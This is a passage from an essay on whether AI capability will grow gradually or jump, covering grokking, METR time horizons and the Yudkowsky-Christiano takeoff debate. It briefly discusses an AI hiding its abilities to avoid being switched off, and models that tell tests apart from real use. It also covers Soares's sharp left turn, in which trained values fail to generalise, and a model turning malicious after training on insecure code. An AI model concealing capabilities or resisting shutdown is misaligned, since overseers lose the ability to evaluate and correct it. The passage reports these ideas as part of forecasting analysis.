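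It also doesn't cover every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tracked models of several sizes through pretraining. Even with a continuous score, performance on some tests stayed at chance until next-token loss fell below a certain value, then began to improve.

### Grokking

A neural network can gain an ability suddenly during training, without any change in its size. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described an example in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on half of the possible problems in a kind of arithmetic that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all of these problems right but did no better than guessing on the other half. It had apparently memorised the answers. As training continued, it learned to solve the problems it had never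 seen, somewhere between 100,000 and a million steps.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens in the meantime, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their network added numbers modulo 113, which means that it started again from 0 after 112. It had learned to treat each number as an angle and to add two numbers by combining rotations, using identities such as

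$$\cos(\omega(a+b))=\cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b)-\sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

where *a* and *b* are the numbers and ω sets how far one unit turns the dial. On a clock face, going round by nine hours and then by five ends at two, which is the right answer to 9 + 5.

Once the researchers knew the method, they could measure how much of it the network had learned at any point in training by removing the parts of the computation that used rotations and checking how much worse the network did on its training problems. In their main run, the network memorised the answers in about the first 1,400 passes through the data. The rotation method then developed steadily over another 8,000 passes, but performance on new problems stayed poor because the memorised answers still interfered. Training included a penalty on large weights, and memorising needs larger weights than the rotation method does, so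 the penalty eventually removed the memorised answers and accuracy on new problems rose sharply.

So the leap came at the end of a gradual process that ordinary test scores had not shown. The researchers had to understand one tiny network in detail to see this. They designed the measurement after they had found the network's method, and nobody could have designed one in advance for an ability that no one yet understood.

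### Transitions that remain

A language model sees most of its training text only once, so it isn't obvious that grokking matters in its training. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for it in saved checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They found that the model went from memorising to generalising, but at different times for different groups of data. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) reports something similar. When the researchers split up the training loss, they found sudden improvements on particular kinds of example that didn't show in the smooth average.

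If a model learns thousands of skills, each quite abruptly but at a different time, its average loss will fall smoothly. The smooth loss curve often cited as evidence of gradual progress is therefore compatible with a sudden change in any one skill, including the ability to detect internal disturbances, which appeared late in OLMo's pretraining. A sudden change in most skills at once is much harder to reconcile with a smooth curve.

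Chance can also produce a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of the same small networks, changing only the random seed. On tasks with longer inputs than those in training, the copies tended either to succeed or to fail, with few in between, and the odds of success changed gradually with size. Suppose the odds are 20 per cent for a small network, 50 for a medium one and 80 for a large one. The average over many copies rises steadily, but a laboratory that trains one network of each size will most likely see failure turn into success between one size and the next. For a company that can afford only one run of its largest model, that jump is real, even if the average over many runs would have risen gradually.

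The best-known recent candidate for a sudden jump in a commercial model's abilities is Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. Anthropic thought the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats the announcement as evidence of a massive leap if Anthropic is right, but also reports the sceptics' objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. The next model in the family, Claude Mythos 5, improved only modestly on such benchmarks. An attempt to break into a computer fails if any step fails, so even steady improvement at the individual steps should produce a sharp rise in successful attacks.

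### METR's time horizon

The jump that worries people who expect an intelligence explosion is one in general capability, for which a single test is too narrow. The most widely used broader measure is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its results:

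$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. It is also an average over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports, for example, that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

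In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase each year. Exponential growth fitted the data much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, gave almost the same doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues included longer and more open-ended tasks and put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

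The pace has therefore roughly doubled since the early years, but it isn't clear that it is still rising. The November doubling time is longer than 89 days, though the two estimates come from different tasks, and the choice of tasks affects the result. In January, new tasks and testing software had cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, already put growth at about ten times a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no slowdown.

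The trend is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) counted failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. That makes sense, because an error that makes every task look 40 per cent too short lowers every model's horizon by the same proportion and doesn't affect the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would affect it, and that is a real possibility if METR happened to give its hardest tasks to its best people.

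Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a distortion of this more troublesome kind. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Models passed through the easier range between those dates, so part of the acceleration around 2024 may be an artefact of the scale.

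It is also uncertain how far the trend extends beyond tasks that a program can check. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. For the best models of September, he converted benchmark scores into an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI. He also found that growth at OpenAI between June and October was much slower than the trend predicts. Harder assignments could explain part of this, but probably not a gap of that size.

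### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was above the trend

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores that the model represented six months of progress in two. Outside estimates placed it in line with the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A reader pointed out to Todd that both results used Anthropic's data. The outside estimates had only converted Anthropic's scores to the Epoch scale so that people could compare them with those of rival companies' models.

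METR's own test could have settled the matter, but the model was too good for it. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The starting point is just as vague. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trend would take 12 hours to

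$$12\times 2^{2/3.6}\approx 17.6 \text{ hours}$$

in two months, so a horizon of 16 hours would be almost exactly on trend. A horizon of 55 hours would be eight months of progress in two. The measurement is compatible with either.

A prediction made before the test is a little more informative. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) used the relation between general benchmark scores and time horizons in earlier models to predict a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos. METR's lower limit matches this, which is some evidence that the model's ability on long tasks did not leap beyond what its other scores implied.

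Todd had proposed the 80 per cent horizon as a better test because it involves shorter tasks, and suggested that about 6 hours would confirm an acceleration. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, which is not a strong source, gives 3 hours and 6 minutes, only about half that threshold. But Todd puts Opus 4.6 at about one hour, and at 3.6 months per doubling, going from one hour to 3.1 hours takes nearly six months. By this measure Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of schedule, though both figures have a large margin of error.

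### A jump in level and a change in slope

Being ahead of schedule can mean that a model has brought some progress forward, or that all later progress will be faster. If a score rises by *b* points a year, a break at time *t*₀ changes it to

$$y(t)=a+bt+J+k\,(t-t_0)$$

where *a* is the starting level, *J* is a jump in level that happens once, and *k* is a change in slope, which adds more every year. On Anthropic's index, dprkay reads METR's newer trend as about 29 points a year. METR estimates this to be 1.9 times the earlier rate, which must therefore have been about 15. A single jump of 5 points puts a company four months ahead of its old trend and leaves it there. A change in slope from 15 to 29 also puts it about 5 points ahead after four months, but after two years the lead is 28 points. The first model or two after a break can't distinguish between these cases.

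The scores of the later, unreleased models that Mowshowitz pointed to suggest a change in slope, with or without a step up at Mythos Preview. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger finds the same pattern at two companies. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company's scores followed a roughly straight line before the change and a steeper one after it. The two speedups didn't compound, since the frontier isn't now moving four times as fast as it was before 2024. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, for which there was little early data.

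Even next-token loss shows a break of this kind. In a dispute over METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining data, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) accepts that the improvement speeds up around March 2026, but suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the speed-up would be a jump in level spread over several models, which looks like a steeper slope until the backlog runs out and the old slope returns.

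Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a big leap on one index may be an ordinary step on another. Converting a jump into the equivalent months of earlier progress helps only when the jump is small, because a large one requires extending the old trend far beyond the data.

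With that reservation, the record since 2019 contains changes in slope and perhaps one modest jump in level. Even the least cautious estimates put Mythos Preview some months ahead of the trend, far short of a discontinuity of ten years' progress in one step. Jumps that people had good reason to expect have also not happened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having seen reasonably strong arguments that much larger training runs and more reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Several companies did carry out training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but METR estimated at the time that GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

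## Arguments for and against a discontinuity

A record without large jumps in AI progress is consistent with either a future stall or a future leap. People's reasons for expecting one or the other therefore matter more than the past trend, and recent years have tested some of those reasons.

### What Sutton and LeCun think is missing

In *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel interviews the best-known holder of the missing-step view. Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks language models are a dead end. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he argues that predicting the next token is not a goal because the prediction doesn't affect which token comes next. Without a goal, he says, a system can't tell a better action from a worse one. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it does something.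 He also argues that the model doesn't change when something unexpected happens.

This is a fair description of pretraining, but reinforcement learning supplies the kind of goal Sutton wants. Patel argued that a model which wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of getting mathematics right. Sutton replied that finding a proof is a kind of computation, while facts about the physical world have to come from experience. This reply narrows his objection considerably. A coding agent that runs a program and reads the error message also finds out what its action caused.

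Making such lessons last is harder. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton complains that a model's weights never change while people use it. He and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. Whatever a system learned beforehand will therefore poorly approximate the part of the world it ends up in, so it has to keep learning there.

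They reject synthetic training data for the same reason. Javed asks who would generate that data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. At present, its production probably wouldn't continue for long. Even the self-play system that wrote its own theorems needed people to inspect its problems and rewrite its instructions.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replies that a whole system can learn continually without the language model changing. Agents that keep notes or rewrite their scaffolds already learn in this sense. Nobody knows how far notes can replace changes to the weights. Sutton proposes an agent that sets itself subproblems and learns a skill for solving each one. Hu (2026) reports in *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton* that Sutton admits nobody can build such an agent yet, and thinks general AI may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

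The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects that text is too thin a source. He left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Yang (2026), in *Training AI on Text Alone Can Never Reach Human-Level Intelligence*, a Chinese report on a recent interview, gives his calculation. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that is at most 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve:

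$$16{,}000\times 3{,}600\ \text{s}\times 2\ \text{MB/s}\approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

So a small child has already seen about as much data as the model will read. But counting bytes is a poor way to compare them, because each moment of vision nearly repeats the last, and people blind from birth still learn physics. LeCun's conclusion is also about training on text alone, while leading models now train on images too.

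Sutton and Javed have founded a company of their own, Oak Lab, so all three men would gain if language models fell short. (The companies that sell language models have the opposite interest.)

### Missing steps that models have since taken

The natural reply to the discontinuity objection is that critics have to name the missing step and say how to test for it. Otherwise they can always propose another one after each success. Some critics have made claims specific enough to test, and those claims proved wrong.

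Mathematics is the clearest case of researchers underestimating AI progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one in September 2026. Benjamin Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted something like this in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

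Todd had given it a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had suspected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, which is the kind of missing step that critics propose. In mathematics, that gap turned out to be small or absent.

There are similar results for other steps on a smaller scale. Othello-GPT learned a usable model of the board from lists of moves, and the Sokoban agent learned to plan without a built-in planning procedure. The evidence so far leaves two steps open. Agents given six days on a research question did not abandon failing ideas when they should have, and an improved research agent was not clearly better at improving other agents.

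The mathematical results weaken the general claim that training on human text and checkable rewards can only rearrange what people already know. They don't refute Sutton, who had already treated mathematics as a separate case.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that even a working loop of self-improvement would probably not keep accelerating, because good ideas get harder to find, some part of the process always becomes a bottleneck, and physical resources run short. He adds that performance on many tasks rises only steadily while computing power rises exponentially. The singularity hypothesis requires accelerating growth to continue for a long time, so he thinks its defenders need unusually strong evidence and haven't supplied it.

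One of his examples is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace. Put into the growth model for a laboratory, these figures give

$$r\approx\frac{(\ln 2)/2}{(\ln 18)/43}\approx\frac{0.347}{0.067}\approx 5$$

Under that model, progress speeds up whenever *r* is above 1. So if better chips had done the research on later chips, in proportion to their quality, chip progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. Thorstad therefore needs evidence of bottlenecks as well as of growing difficulty. Chips have obvious bottlenecks, since a new factory takes years to build however clever its designer is.

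### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

The argument for a jump became famous in 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes that debate and a later one that followed from it. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many inventions over decades each made the next one easier. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to superintelligent in somewhere between a few hours and a few years.

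Hanson also thought that the first such systems would be copies of human brains, which now looks unlikely. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has since become the main defender of gradual progress. He reasons that anyone who can build an impressive machine this year could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and that the worse one would still have been useful. But he also gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

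Yudkowsky answers that some technologies have no useful worse version. Neither the Wright brothers' aeroplane nor the first atomic bomb was an enlarged version of an earlier, worse one. On this view, the first transformative AI will come from a discovery about how to make machines truly intelligent, not from a larger language model.

If general self-direction needs one further idea, capability could jump when somebody finds it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds this argument weak, because people have invented many simple things and large discontinuities are still rare. But anyone who shares Sutton's diagnosis should take the possibility seriously. Sutton thinks that catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones, is "totally curable".

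Yudkowsky's other argument is recursive self-improvement. Christiano's reply is that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it, and will already speed things up. Yudkowsky objects that feedback loops don't work so smoothly. In a nuclear reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the outcome depends on whether the multiplication factor is above or below 1:

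$$0.999^{10{,}000}\approx 0.00005,\qquad 1.001^{10{,}000}\approx 22{,}000$$

In a nuclear chain reaction, a tiny change in the multiplication factor decides whether the reaction dies out or explodes. The mathematics is right, but the speed also depends on how long each generation takes. Neutrons can go through 10,000 generations in about a second. An AI system that made itself 0.1 per cent better every month would take 58 years to become twice as good. Crossing the threshold produces a jump only if each round of self-improvement brings a large gain or takes very little time.

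Yudkowsky also expected a warning period of about a month between mediocre self-improvers and great ones, because human history was very short in evolutionary time. The Self-Taught Optimizer, a fairly clear case of a mediocre self-improver, dates from 2023. Three years later, AIDE² could match or beat a human-built research agent, but it was not clear that it could improve the process of improvement. Yudkowsky could reply that rewriting a scaffold is the wrong kind of self-improvement, but the interval already looks much closer to what Christiano expected.

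His point about speed is stronger. He asked whether the next generation of computer chips would still take a year and a half if the minds designing them ran a million times as fast as ours. A year and a half divided by a million is about 47 seconds. Factories and experiments would make the real time far longer, but a trend set by human researchers may not continue once much faster minds do the research.

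He adds that smooth progress could still look sudden, because regulators may keep useful systems off the market and an AI system may hide what it can do to avoid being switched off. Neither possibility is absurd, given that some models represent the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it.

### The evolution analogy

Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Its "objective" was as simple as any training loss, in that organisms that left more descendants passed on more of their genes. Evolution had no foresight, but it produced animals that make tools, describe their own thoughts and study their own origins. So a simple objective and gradual change can produce self-aware tool-makers.

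The example of evolution is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a path is impossible in principle, but it is weaker against Sutton. Evolution worked on bodies in a changing world full of competitors, whereas a base model learns from text that does not change in response to its output.

Yudkowsky also uses the analogy to argue for a fast transition. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase had little effect on the world, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Astral Codex Ten converts the second step to an AI timescale. Chimpanzees and humans are about 7 million years apart, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution, which is equivalent to only about a year in the history of AI since 1955.

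Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology or science. If small changes would have made them much better at these things, selection would not have favored those changes until they also helped with survival. AI companies, by contrast, are trying hard to make their systems useful, and will make every easy improvement as soon as they find it. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Its sales would leap once it opened one, but few companies would go that long without one.

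AI Impacts adds that humans may not have been far ahead of other hominids at what evolution did select for. It also suggests that much of human success may come from groups sharing discoveries through language rather than from cleverer individuals.

Yudkowsky accepts that optimising for generality should change the shape of the curve. But he points out that brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals were general enough to build nuclear plants. He sees no reason why a system with most of that generality must come first and have an effect in proportion to it.

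*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by AI researcher Richard Ngo, examines Christiano's reply, which Ngo calls the "changing selection pressures" argument. He asks whether simple changes to chimpanzees would really have made them much better at accumulating culture, and whether developers will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their systems. Working through the argument moved him slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thinks the answer to the first question is obviously yes, since humans did evolve, so the argument depends on whether developers will overlook such changes.

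Large gains in an ability are sometimes available for almost no effort when nobody has been optimising for it. In the concept-injection experiments, nobody had been optimising for introspection, and adding accurate information to the prompt made a Qwen model report injections far more often. Christiano's argument is weakest for abilities like this, which no company sells or measures. It works best for coding and AI research, where companies look hard for every gain, and these abilities matter most for an intelligence explosion.

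### Soares's sharp left turn

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a different kind of discontinuity in 2022. In his "sharp left turn", an AI system's abilities suddenly start carrying over to many new fields, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not.

His reason is that the world corrects bad reasoning but not bad values. A system with a false belief about chemistry will see its experiments fail, so many different routes lead to much the same skills. A system that has learned a slightly wrong version of kindness will meet no such failure, and its skills will work just as well. He again uses humans as his example. Our intelligence carried over from the savannah to the laboratory, but evolution's "goal" of spreading our genes did not, as contraception shows.

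The argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first, that values generalise less reliably than skills, is plausible. Hubinger and colleagues' agent has this fault, since it navigates skilfully but to the wrong target, red furniture. But values can also generalise broadly, as they did when a model trained on insecure code became malicious.

The other claim, that skills will spread to new fields abruptly, doesn't follow from the difference between values and skills. If skills spread slowly, values could still fail in the same way, but developers would have more chances to notice the failure in weaker systems.

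### When fast growth counts as gradual

Christiano made his view testable by predicting that there will be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, so even the "gradual" change he predicts would be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen.

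Even perfectly smooth progress can fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy with two parts, one that AI produces and one that it doesn't. AI output may grow steadily for years before it is large enough to matter. According to a comment on the post, if the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, the result depends on whether AI output more than triples each year.

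| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, relative to the rest | Growth of total output in the four years before | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 97% | 119% | Yes |
| 5 times | 32% | 49% | No |
| 10 times | 12% | 26% | No |

In the last row, AI output has grown at a constant exponential rate the whole time, yet world output grows by only about a quarter in four years and then doubles in one. This would look like a discontinuity to someone who watched only world output, even though AI output was continuing an old trend.

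Daniel Kokotajlo looked through the history of world output for similar cases, in which output doubled in some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. One case comes close: output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. He doesn't count it because output had doubled over the 1,200 years up to 1200, and it fell after 1100.

So far, AI has had no large effect on world output. Neither doubling has begun, so we can't yet use the test to decide between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views.

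### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts, a research group, approached the question through the history of technology. It measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. In 2007, for example, chess programs made a jump of a little over five years. The group leaves out the first appearance of something new, because going from no scooters to one would count as an infinite jump.

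Early on, AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and knew of several other likely ones. By 2020 it had examined 37 trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. It chose some of the trends because people had suggested that they contained jumps, so such jumps are probably much rarer among technologies in general.

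Large jumps are therefore rare but possible. The atomic bomb is a difficult case for Christiano's argument, because a great deal of effort and money went into it, yet no useful intermediate version came first. But most of the ten events concern a single measure, such as the length of a bridge, and the rest of the economy changed little.

AI Impacts isn't convinced that general AI is likely to be an exception, though it considers the question open. It says quantitative models showing a very fast feedback loop would change its mind. Cunningham and colleagues have since built a quantitative model of AI research, but they roughly estimate that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

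### Predictions for the mid-2020s

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky also expected steady growth until a sudden end. They eventually bet on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Astral Codex Ten had said in advance that this result should move people a little towards Yudkowsky's view. That seems right, since fast progress can still be continuous.

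Christiano's more relevant prediction was that surprises such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, would become far less common once the field had hundreds of billions of dollars. He attributed past surprises to a lack of interest and money. That money has since arrived, and OpenAI and Anthropic had combined yearly revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd. Broad measures of capability since 2019 show changes in slope and perhaps one modest jump, which fits Christiano's expectation well.

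People who expected slow progress did worse than either of them. In 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of his panel, and AI reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters, who have the best records on political events, underestimated progress most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

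*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, made many precise predictions and ended in an intelligence explosion during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July they raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the February figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. The speed-up of AI research, which the scenario depends on, was only 17 per cent of the predicted amount.

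*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that Kokotajlo's older forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was similarly uneven. Its technical predictions held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

### What the AI Futures Project assumes

The project's November 2026 forecast was much more dramatic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

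Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. The chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

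They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
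| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

None of these methods depends on a discontinuity, and the straight-line estimate doesn't even assume that progress will accelerate further. Someone can therefore reject Yudkowsky's whole case for a jump and still expect AI to take over AI research within about a year.

Most of the methods use evidence from the same company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. It also seems odd that the research speed-up could be far behind the *AI 2027* scenario early in the year and, as Lifland and colleagues now calculate, five months ahead of it in November. AI's contribution may have risen that quickly, or the estimates may be too rough to support such precise dates.

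*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the 1.7-fold figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as a major cause but did not rule out more computing power for experiments. A laboratory whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more chips. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI.

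He also doubts what staff say about their own productivity. For AI's help alone to explain METR's result, it would have to make researchers about seven times as fast. On the same assumptions, Anthropic should then rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the newest models. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compared its newest models with the older GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, so his figure leaves out the speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself.

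His other objection concerns the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that beats experts at nearly everything. Lifland and colleagues' model treats this as another milestone of AI research. Many people with longer timelines think the step depends on data from other fields, which a laboratory can't produce by thinking faster. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, so it contains no evidence either way. Better evidence would come from fields such as law or surgery, where outcomes arrive slowly and no program can check the work. If models improved in those fields as quickly as they do at coding, without large new datasets from them, the forecast's last step would look much more likely.
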